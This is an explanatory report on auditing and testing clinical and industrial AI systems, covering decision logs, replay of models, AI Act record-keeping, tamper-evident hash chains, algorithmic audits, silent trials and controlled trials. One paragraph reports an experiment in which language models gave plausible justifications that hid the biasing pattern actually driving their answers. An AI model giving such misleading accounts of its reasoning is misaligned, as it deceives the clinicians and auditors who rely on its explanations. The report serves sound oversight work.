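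A reviewer who passes every such test can still miss errors that are visible only as a pattern over time, such as the AI tool's low grades for deviations at the packaging site. Someone therefore also needs to compare results across months and sites.

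## Auditability: records that let others reconstruct a recommendation

People need records to compare results across months and sites, answer a complaint or find out why a reactor shut down. To make recommendations auditable, a hospital or plant has to decide what to record before it switches the system on, because it can't later recover a reading or a screen that nobody saved.

### The record of one sepsis alert

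Suppose a sepsis model scores every patient hourly. At 02:00 a man recovering from surgery gets a score above the alert threshold. A nurse opens his chart at 02:47 and rejects the alert, but by morning he clearly has sepsis. Seven months later, his family asks whether the hospital could have treated him sooner. A complete record, with invented entries, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
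|---|---|---|
| Times | Score calculated at 02:00; alert seen at 02:47; reply at 02:48 | Whether the delay arose in the software or on the ward |
| Inputs and sources | White cell count 16.4, ready in the laboratory at 23:30 but received at 01:55; heart rate 118, from the bedside monitor at 01:52; lactate missing | Whether the model had wrong, old or missing data |
| Versions | Model 3.2; input software 5.1; threshold 0.60 | Which other patients the same fault could have affected |
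| Output | Score 0.71; alert issued | Whether the system gave a warning, and how close the case was to the threshold |
| Confidence | Check for unfamiliar inputs passed | Whether the system should have withheld the alert |
| Screen | Wording of the alert; heart rate and white cell count listed as main inputs | What the nurse could have known from the alert |
| Action and reason | Nurse's identity; "no infection suspected"; "pain after surgery" | Who considered the alert, and why they rejected it |
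| Outcome | Blood cultures at 07:40; antibiotics at 08:05; a doctor's later review confirmed sepsis | Whether the alert was right |

The record has to contain a copy of the inputs the model received rather than a link to the patient's chart, because staff may later correct the chart. The copy should also include any value the software filled in for a missing test, since the model uses that value as if it had been measured.

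The outcome is often the hardest field to complete. Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out a method for investigating the errors of clinical AI in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). They point out that hospitals don't routinely collect the correct answer for each case once a system is in use. Auditors may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as adverse event registers and user feedback, and should state its limits.

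The hospital should record every score, including those that trigger no alert, because otherwise it can't investigate missed cases. A hospital that scores 500 patients every hour would produce about 4.4 million scores a year. At 5 kilobytes each, they would take up about 22 gigabytes, so storage space is rarely a good reason not to keep them.

### The record in a control room

A plant's record has the same fields, but the inputs are harder to capture. If the panel recommends switching a methanol tank to its backup nitrogen supply, the record must include the pressure and flow readings from the preceding minutes, because the model may respond to a trend. It must also include each sensor's status, the active alarms and the operating mode. Without the operating mode, an investigator can't tell whether the plant was in start-up, a mode in which nobody had tested the panel.

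A plant's data historian often saves space by storing a reading only when it changes by more than a set amount. Investigators who rebuild a model's inputs from the historian may therefore get slightly different values from those the model received. Saving a separate copy of the inputs avoids this problem.

The record should show which suggestion was on the screen, whether the operator accepted it, what the operator changed, and how the tank pressure responded. If another suggestion replaced the first after 40 seconds, the record should include both. The plant also needs a list of its AI components and anything that relies on them, as CISA recommends. Without that list, investigators may not know which logs to ask for.

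### Replaying a static model

With a static model, an investigator can often repeat the original calculation:

1. Retrieve the stored inputs, together with the model, input software and threshold that were in use at the time.
2. Run the model and compare the result with the logged score, allowing for tiny rounding differences.
3. If the scores differ, look for something nobody recorded, such as an update to a software library.
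4. If they match, change one input at a time to see what difference it would have made.

The last step can answer the family's question. The log shows a score of 0.48 at midnight, when the model was still using the previous evening's white cell count. The investigator replays the calculation with the count the laboratory had finished at 23:30 and gets 0.63. If the model had received that count promptly, the alert would have been available two hours earlier. The hospital therefore needs to repair a faulty data connection, which it would have missed if it had looked only at the nurse's reply. Replay can't show whether the nurse would have accepted the earlier alert.

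If a model retrains every night, the hospital has to archive each version. Investigators may also want to know how a version came about. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the AI Act for engineers, suggests giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers so that someone can trace a model back to its data and reconstruct how it was made.

A matching replay confirms that the stored model produces the logged score from the stored inputs, but not that the inputs were accurate or the score correct.

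### Why language models are harder to reconstruct

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so running it again may not reproduce the original advice. For example, if a hospital's assistant recommended antibiotic B, investigators might later submit the same case 20 times. If B appears six times, they can estimate that the model recommends it in between 12% and 54% of runs (a 95% confidence interval). That adds little, since the log already showed that B was a possible answer. If B never appears, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the result wouldn't prove that the log was false.

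The test also assumes that the model and everything it received are unchanged. Along with the doctor's question, the software may send the model standing instructions that the doctor never sees and passages retrieved from a hospital guideline. By the time of the investigation, someone may have rewritten the instructions or revised the guideline. The supplier may also have updated the model without changing its name or telling the hospital.

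The hospital therefore has to keep the original exchange instead of relying on its ability to regenerate it. The record should include:

- the complete text sent to the model, including standing instructions and earlier messages;
- the retrieved passages, with the title and version of each document;
- the results of any calculations or database searches the model used;
- the supplier's exact model identifier and the settings that control randomness;
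- the answer as the model returned it, and as the doctor saw it after any filtering.

Records alone won't allow an exact replay of a recommendation if the supplier has withdrawn the version of the system that produced it. A contract can require the supplier to give advance notice of updates and to keep earlier versions available for investigations.

Many language models also give reasons for their answers. These reasons belong in the record because they may have influenced the doctor, but they aren't evidence of how the model reached its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and when it was wrong they gave plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern.

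An investigator can partly test the reason an assistant gives for a recommendation. If the assistant said it chose an antibiotic because of poor kidney function, the investigator can change the kidney result to normal and run both versions of the case many times. If the recommendations hardly differ between the two, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive.

### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. For other systems, the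 appliedAI Institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider could therefore argue that a sepsis log without a full copy of the inputs is sufficient, although such a log would be of little use to the family in the example.

| Article | Who must keep the records | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-system documents and documents from the notified body | Until 10 years after the system is placed on the market or put into service |
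| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Appropriate to the intended purpose; at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Appropriate to the intended purpose; at least six months |

Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them before the family complained. The requirement to keep logs for an appropriate period is a good argument for keeping clinical logs much longer, because patients may not discover an injury or bring a claim for years.

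The words "under its control" can also leave gaps. If the supplier's cloud service holds the scores and the hospital holds the nurses' replies, neither alone can reconstruct the alert. The contract should specify who keeps each field and how quickly the other party can obtain it. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

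The European Commission has the power to remove duties in Articles 12, 18 and 19 that duplicate device law, but this power does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26.

Authorities can demand access to the provider's logs under Article 21. Patients have no such right under these articles, but under Article 15 of the GDPR they can ask for their personal data, which would normally include their scores.

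### Electronic records in medicines manufacturing

Medicine manufacturers in the United States have worked under electronic-record rules since 1997, when the federal regulation 21 CFR Part 11 took effect. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that record when operators create, change or delete an electronic record, without hiding the earlier entry. Manufacturers must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as approval or review. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use enforcement discretion for some of these requirements, including those on audit trails, but manufacturers must still satisfy the underlying manufacturing rules.

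Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guide covers computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, recording all relevant changes and deletions. They should also document the reasons and review the audit trail regularly. In 2025 the Commission put a revised draft out for consultation, together with the draft Annex 22. *EU GMP Guide*, a notice from the specialist publisher GMP-Verlag, reports that the revised Annex 11 strengthens the requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and security.

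If an operator changes a crystallisation temperature from 62 to 58°C, an audit trail in this sense should identify the operator and preserve the old value. It won't necessarily contain the AI model's inputs, or show that the panel recommended 55°C and the operator rejected that. A manufacturer that wants to reconstruct the decision has to add those fields itself. It makes sense to keep them for as long as the batch documentation, which EU rules require to be kept for at least five years after the batch is certified.

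### Standards for AI logs

Two draft standards may fill in some of the detail that the AI Act leaves out. One, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model for events. Developers are meant to use it with a risk management system, which suggests they will still have to decide which events matter for a particular product.

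The European draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), concerns the Act more directly. The European standards bodies sent the May draft to their members for comment. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to record, what deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions must contain. It distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes in its users or environment. For a sepsis alert, a new laboratory analyser and a move to another ward could both be worth recording.

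Neither standard was final when Smith (2026) wrote *Two standards, one architecture* in June, though the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives June 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave less than six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, and about 14 months before those for medical devices. Providers who wait for the final text may have little time to redesign their logs.

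### Tampering, clocks and access

After an accident, the people who control the log may have reasons to change it. One protection is to store entries where the software can add new ones but can't overwrite old ones. Another is a hash chain, which makes changes detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short code that changes if a single character changes. Each entry receives a code calculated from its own contents and the code of the entry before it:

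hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 500 in a hash chain, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to an outside organisation. Anyone can then compare the hospital's chain with the outside copy. A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it, or that the software never recorded an event. Numbering the hourly scores consecutively would at least expose gaps.

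Clock errors can change the apparent cause of an event. Suppose the alert system records an alert at 03:05 and the prescribing system records an antibiotic order at 03:02, so the doctor seems to have acted before the alert. If the alert system's clock was five minutes fast, the alert actually came at 03:00 and may have prompted the order. Hospitals should synchronise the clocks automatically and record any corrections. They should also store times in a form unaffected by daylight saving, because one hour occurs twice when the clocks go back in autumn. In a plant, an error of two seconds can reverse the recorded order of an alarm and an automatic shutdown.

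Staff who use or maintain the system shouldn't be able to edit the log. A nurse who selected the wrong reply should add a correction and leave the original visible. The organisation also needs to record who reads the log, since it contains sensitive information. In CISA's example of a generator maintenance system, the requirements include logging any access to or change in aggregated data.

### Privacy and trade secrets

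A log detailed enough to reconstruct a sepsis alert contains a patient's test results and each nurse's response. Data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The hospital can replace names with codes and store the key that links them separately, but someone who knows the date of an operation and a few unusual results may still recognise the patient.

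Keeping full records only for complaints and accidents would protect privacy better, but it would make error rates impossible to calculate. A reasonable compromise is to keep all records for an initial period, then keep only those from alerts, complaints and known misses, plus a random sample of the rest.

If managers use the log to discipline nurses for rejecting alerts, nurses will learn to choose whichever reply causes them the least trouble, and the recorded reasons will become less reliable. The hospital should therefore tell staff in advance who will read their replies and for what purpose, and a plant should do the same for its operators.

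Industrial plants also have confidential data, since process readings can reveal how a company makes a product and when it is running at full capacity. CISA warns that if a supplier trains a model on such data, the model may retain the information long after the readings have lost their immediate use. A plant can share logs for an investigation while forbidding the supplier to train on them.

Suppliers rarely let outsiders inspect a model's code and parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and receiving the outputs, usually through a web portal or programming interface. They want developers to allow these "black-box audits". Investigators need access to the version that was in use at the time, because the supplier may have fixed the fault in later versions.

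Regulators can sometimes see information that the public can't, and the AI Act requires them to keep what they obtain from providers confidential. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with a supplier of its components, such as a language model, on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain notice of model updates.

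### The medical algorithmic audit

Records are useful only if someone examines them. The procedure that Liu and colleagues propose adapts an earlier framework by Raji and colleagues for auditing AI inside companies. For the ward's sepsis alert, it would work as follows:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor states the intended use, such as detecting sepsis in adults on general wards, and the intended impact, such as earlier treatment. The auditor also names outcomes that would be unacceptable.
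2. **Mapping.** The auditor traces the data from the patient to the screen, describes the care before and after the alert, and lists what could go wrong at each step.
3. **Collecting evidence.** The auditor gathers the datasets or descriptions of them, the data-flow diagram, the model's version history, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model.
4. **Testing.** The auditor looks for common features among the false alerts and missed cases, compares subgroups of patients, and changes inputs deliberately to see when the model fails.
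5. **Reflection.** The auditor weighs the errors against the intended use and recommends what to do about them.

During mapping, the auditor ranks the risks with a score that combines how severe a failure would be, how often it might occur and how easily staff could detect it. Suppose the auditor multiplies only severity and frequency, each rated from 1 to 4. Missed sepsis after surgery might score 4 × 3 = 12, and false alerts for dehydrated patients 2 × 4 = 8, so the auditor would investigate the missed cases first. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk.

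They give the complete training data a low priority. A neural network can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still perform poorly in use. A description of the data is often more helpful, for example if it shows that the developer included few surgical patients.

The next step depends on who can change the system. The developer might retrain the model or narrow its intended use. The hospital might add a human check, exclude some patients or stop using the alert. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing beforehand on a minimum level of performance below which staff withdraw the system immediately, so that nobody has to debate the limit after an accident. The final report contains the evidence, test results and decisions, and the auditor plans a repeat audit.

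### Two investigations that depended on records

The procedure's accompanying example is an audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The software was wrong in 2.5% of cases. While reviewing the errors, the auditor noticed that many of the patients had abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. The team then labelled all such cases in the dataset, including those the software had read correctly, and found an error rate of 50% among them.

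A file of only the mistakes would have shown that many involved abnormal bones, but not how often the software failed on such patients. The auditor also had the test images, the model, heat maps and design documents for each component. The audit led to a recommendation for closer monitoring and, if further evidence confirmed the problem, for excluding patients with deformed hips.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who conducted the audit, was also lead author of the study that validated the software, according to the citation in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022). A hospital with only its own logs and a supplier's web portal would have had much more difficulty establishing the same pattern.

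The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that contained no AI, shows what can happen without adequate records. In March 1986, one in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient a massive overdose while the screen displayed only "Malfunction 54". The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the hospital returned the machine to use. Three weeks later it gave another patient an overdose, and both patients died.

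The hospital's physicist finally reproduced the fault with the help of the operator, who remembered what she had typed. The fault occurred when she corrected an entry quickly. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who later studied the accidents, recommended building audit trails into such software from the beginning. A time-stamped record of the operator's keystrokes might have led the engineers to the fault before the second patient was treated.

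## Testing before deployment

The Therac-25's fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry quickly, which happens in daily work but may never happen in a test. Similarly, an AI model can do well on stored data and fail on a ward or in a control room. Hospitals and plants therefore test in stages, each closer to real use than the last.

| In a hospital | In a plant | What the stage can show | What it can't show |
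|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test on stored cases | Replay of historical data | Error rates on known cases | Whether live data will look the same |
| Validation at another site | Simulator | Performance with different patients, or with faults too rare or dangerous to wait for | Problems with the user's own data feeds |
| Silent trial | Advice recorded but not shown | Performance on live data | How people will respond |
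| Supervised pilot | Advice shown, with no link to control | How staff use the advice and what gets in their way | Whether results are better than without it |
| Controlled trial | Site acceptance | Trial: the effect on patients. Acceptance: whether the installed system meets its specification | Trial: the effect in other settings. Acceptance: whether the advice does any good |

### A held-out test for tablet inspection

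A held-out test uses cases that the developers set aside when they built the model. Clauses 3 to 7 of PIC/S's draft Annex 22 set out how a medicine manufacturer should run one. The example here applies them to an invented model that uses camera images to flag film-coated tablets for an operator to reject.

The manufacturer first describes the model's task and the full range of images it will receive. Most show a clean white tablet in good light, but some show a tablet on its edge, dust on the lens or the slightly creamier coating of a second supplier. The description also covers inputs that could mislead the model, such as blurred images. The manufacturer then divides the range into subgroups by tablet press and type of defect. An expert on the process takes responsibility for the description, and the manufacturer approves it before acceptance testing starts.

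The expert also sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The model should do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer first has to find out how well its human inspectors perform.

| Test tablets | Human inspectors | Criterion for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5% wrongly rejected | At most 1.5% wrongly rejected |
| Chipped edge | 95% caught | At least 95% caught |
| Hairline crack | 80% caught | More than 90% caught |
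| Tablet of another medicine | All 100 caught | Fewer than 1% missed |

The manufacturer requires the model to detect cracks better than its inspectors do, since matching a poor manual process would preserve its faults. A single criterion for all defects would be dangerous because, if one defective tablet in 100 is a different medicine, a model could miss every one of those and still catch 99% of defects overall.

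The test tablets have to cover every subgroup and include both common and rare variations. PIC/S wants a very high degree of correctness in the labels, so two inspectors might judge each tablet independently and a laboratory might settle their disagreements. Wrong labels matter more as the criterion gets stricter. If 0.1% of the labels in a set of 3,000 tablets are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make three mistakes.

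The manufacturer must specify beforehand any processing of the images, such as cropping, and must justify leaving any images out. Removing blurred images would improve the test result, but the camera will also produce them on the production line. PIC/S recommends against using generative AI to create test images or labels.

A test is worthless if the model has learned from the test cases. The manufacturer can photograph the test tablets after training, or set the images aside before it. Images set aside must never have been accessible to the people who build the model, and they stay in one protected store with a log of who opens it. Taking new photographs of tablets used in training isn't enough, because the model might recognise a tablet's particular marks. In a company too small to have separate training and testing teams, someone who may have seen the test data can help with training only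 alongside a colleague who hasn't.

The manufacturer also records how many times it uses the test data, because repeated use makes a pass weaker evidence that the model works. A model that misses 1% of foreign tablets has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 of them without a miss. If developers tried 20 such models and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

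Before the test, the company approves a plan with the criteria, a script for each step and the method of calculation. It must document, investigate and justify any departure from the plan, any failure to meet a criterion and any omission of test data. For example, if a lamp fails during the test and 40 images come out dark, it is reasonable to leave them out if the production line stops whenever a lamp fails, but they belong in the test if the line would keep running. Afterwards, the company keeps the images, the documents and, where relevant, the tablets.

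### How many cases a test needs

PIC/S asks for enough test data in each subgroup to give adequate statistical confidence but doesn't specify a number. Testers can calculate one. If a model's error rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free cases to make such a result unlikely at that rate:

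(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Testers have to choose the size of the test and the permitted number of errors in advance. If they add cases whenever the result disappoints them, a bad model can eventually pass by chance.

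The human inspectors' perfect score on 100 foreign tablets therefore shows only that they miss fewer than about 3%. To meet its own criterion of 1%, the manufacturer needs a test with at least 299 foreign tablets and no misses. A model that misses 0.5%, half the rate the criterion allows, would have only a 22% chance of passing that test. A larger test that permits a few errors would pass such a model more often without lowering the standard.

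The test cases must also be independent. If one damaged punch in the press chips 299 tablets in the same place, testing the model on all of them is closer to testing it on one case than on 299.

### Rare subgroups and rare faults

Each subgroup needs its own sample. Foreign tablets are easy to obtain from other production lines, but naturally cracked ones may not be. Showing that the model misses fewer than 10% of cracks takes at least 29 cracked tablets, and if one tablet in 20,000 has a crack, finding them means searching about 580,000. Collecting cracked tablets from the reject bin is quicker, but the bin contains only the cracks that inspectors noticed, and the manufacturer wants the model to catch the ones they miss. Staff could also crack tablets by hand, though these cracks may not look like natural ones.

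Hospitals have the same difficulty with small groups of patients. Even if an alert had caught all 36 sepsis cases among the multiracial and other patients in the silent trial by Dutta and colleagues, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 8%. Real alerts miss many more, so any estimate of the difference between groups would be very rough.

Serious plant faults are usually too rare to provide enough examples for testing. If a particular fault occurs once every two years, one plant would need 58 years to collect 29 examples. Twenty plants that shared their records could do it in about three years, but only if their equipment was similar enough for the fault to look much the same at each plant. A supplier that claims a 99% detection rate for a rare fault has therefore almost certainly relied on simulated faults, and a buyer should ask how many real ones the tests included.

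### Later patients and other hospitals

After the held-out test, developers try the model on patients from a later period or another place. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's health system does both, using more recent patients and separate groups from its community hospitals. Duke sets targets relative to current practice before it develops a model. It also measures the number of alerts per shift, the time each takes to assess and the consequences of errors, because an accurate model can still create more work than a ward can handle.

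Good results at other hospitals make it less likely that the model has merely learned the practices of one hospital, but they don't guarantee good results at the next, where patients, laboratory equipment and record-keeping may differ.

### A silent trial that stopped a failing model

Developers can check for such differences with a silent trial. *The silent trial*, by Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), describes one that prevented a hospital from using a model that didn't work. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which infants had an obstruction that would need surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on a random 20% of the original dataset.

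Between August and December 2020, a research team ran the model on 523 new kidney observations from 150 patients without showing the predictions to the clinicians. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity rose to 100% but its specificity was zero. A team that tracked only sensitivity would have thought the model had improved.

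Kwong and colleagues looked for the cause instead of moving on to clinical use. The new patients were younger, and their obstruction was more often on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The training images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85 with age and side and 0.84 without them.

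Because the team had used the silent trial to repair the model, the trial no longer counted as an independent test. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. The image-only version caught 99% of obstructed kidneys but flagged 48% of the others. That many false positives might be acceptable for deciding whom to examine further, but would be far too many for deciding on surgery.

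### What else a silent trial can reveal

*DEPLOYR*, a description of software for running models inside a hospital's record system, points out that silent trials can expose broken data connections and badly chosen study groups. For example, developers building a sepsis dataset might exclude patients who left hospital within a day. The live alert has to score every patient, because nobody knows at the time of the first score who will leave that soon. A test on held-out data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those data would exclude the same patients as the training data.

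*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* notes that live data also reflect the hospital's own mix of patients and the way its staff take images. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking how often data are missing, how long the model takes to respond, and how many patients fall outside its intended use. Developers should lock the model at this stage, because results from a version they keep changing are weak evidence of how the version staff use will perform.

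A silent trial can also help a hospital choose settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a silent run of AI for chest X-rays in the British health service informed the configuration and the safety documents the organisation needed before use.

The length of the trial should depend on how many cases of the condition it will capture. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 10,000 encounters to observe 299 cases. The hospital should also decide in advance what the researchers will do if the hidden score suggests a patient is in immediate danger. Telling the doctor could protect the patient, but the trial would no longer be silent for that case, and the researchers would have to report it separately.

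### The supervised pilot

In a pilot, a limited group of staff see the recommendations and a team monitors what happens. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see most of the patients. Penda's system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to review the electronic record during a visit. Green means no concern, yellow marks optional advice, and the clinician must read a red alert before continuing.

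Tests before the pilot had revealed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. They had also shown that advice came too late if the system waited until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, because the clinician had often explained the plan by then. But they hadn't shown how slow the system would become when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

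Clinicians in the pilot also often left red alerts unresolved. In the first month, they did so only slightly less often than colleagues for whom AI Consult ran silently. Penda responded with coaching and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers on this measure. This increased use of the advice but also pressured clinicians to accept advice they might have had good reason to reject. A hospital that copies the method should check a sample of the rejections before treating them as failures.

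A pilot without a comparison group can't establish whether patients benefit. Staff may also perform unusually well under observation, which usually ends before routine use begins.

### Controlled trials: breast cancer screening

A controlled trial compares similar groups with and without the AI system. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it helped them detect cancers.

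According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, among the first 80,033 participants, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* later reported a 29% increase in detected cancers and a 44% reduction in the work of reading mammograms. Some cancers found by screening would never have made the woman ill, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit.

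The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

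The non-inferiority trial was designed to show that AI wasn't worse by more than a chosen margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so AI met this criterion. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial doesn't prove that AI prevents interval cancers, although the university's headline read "fewer missed cancer cases". Screening services still have a good reason to use the system, because it saves radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers. Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%.

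### Controlled trials: language models in primary care

The Penda study reports 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although the two groups it lists add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. Randomizing clinicians was better than randomizing patients, because a clinician who learns something from the system will apply it to the next patient too. Clinicians appeared to learn from AI Consult, since the share of visits in which it initially gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among those who could see the alerts.

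Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This amounts to one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

These doctors could judge only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care. When Penda called patients eight days later, fewer than 40% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

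*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patients' health more carefully. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
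|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Before adjustment, treatment failure was slightly more common with AI, but after adjustment its odds were 23% lower. The likely reason is that the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm.

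As in the first study, the notes were better with AI. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no evidence that AI improved prescribing of antibiotics or malaria medicines, so better notes are weak evidence that patients will recover sooner.

The trial may also have been too small. Most patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would require about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this trial had. Even more would be needed because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

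Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review the advice in 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 42 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An internal audit of an earlier version had found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because at an error rate of 4.2%, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of finding no errors in 99 cases. But in the audit, Penda's own staff rated a random sample of cases, whereas the later review covered only red alerts from a newer version. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified, which may help explain why better advice didn't clearly improve patients' health.

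*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), takes another approach to the problem of judging care from notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and assessed the plans without knowing which had received AI help. The researchers also compared the plans with laboratory tests for common conditions. This design can detect a plan that reads well but is wrong for the patient. It can't measure how the plans affect recovery, because the doctor treated the patient.

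When randomisation isn't possible, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above and just below an alert's threshold, a method known as regression discontinuity. If the sepsis alert triggers at 0.60, patients who score 0.59 and 0.61 should be nearly alike, but only those who score 0.61 trigger it. The comparison shows the alert's effect near the threshold but not for the sickest patients, who may need it most.

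### Recalls and missing validation

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach hospitals without a trial of this kind. The FDA clears nearly all of them through the 510(k) route, which requires the developer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It doesn't require prospective testing on people. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. In three of those trials, the main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as survival. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and could have missed any that began after clearance.

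*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database to examine whether those without clinical validation were more likely to fail. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

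This is an association, and better testing might not have prevented the recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, perhaps because those companies rush products to market or because they have more customers to notice faults. Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries, so a company that tested its device but published nothing would count as having done no validation.

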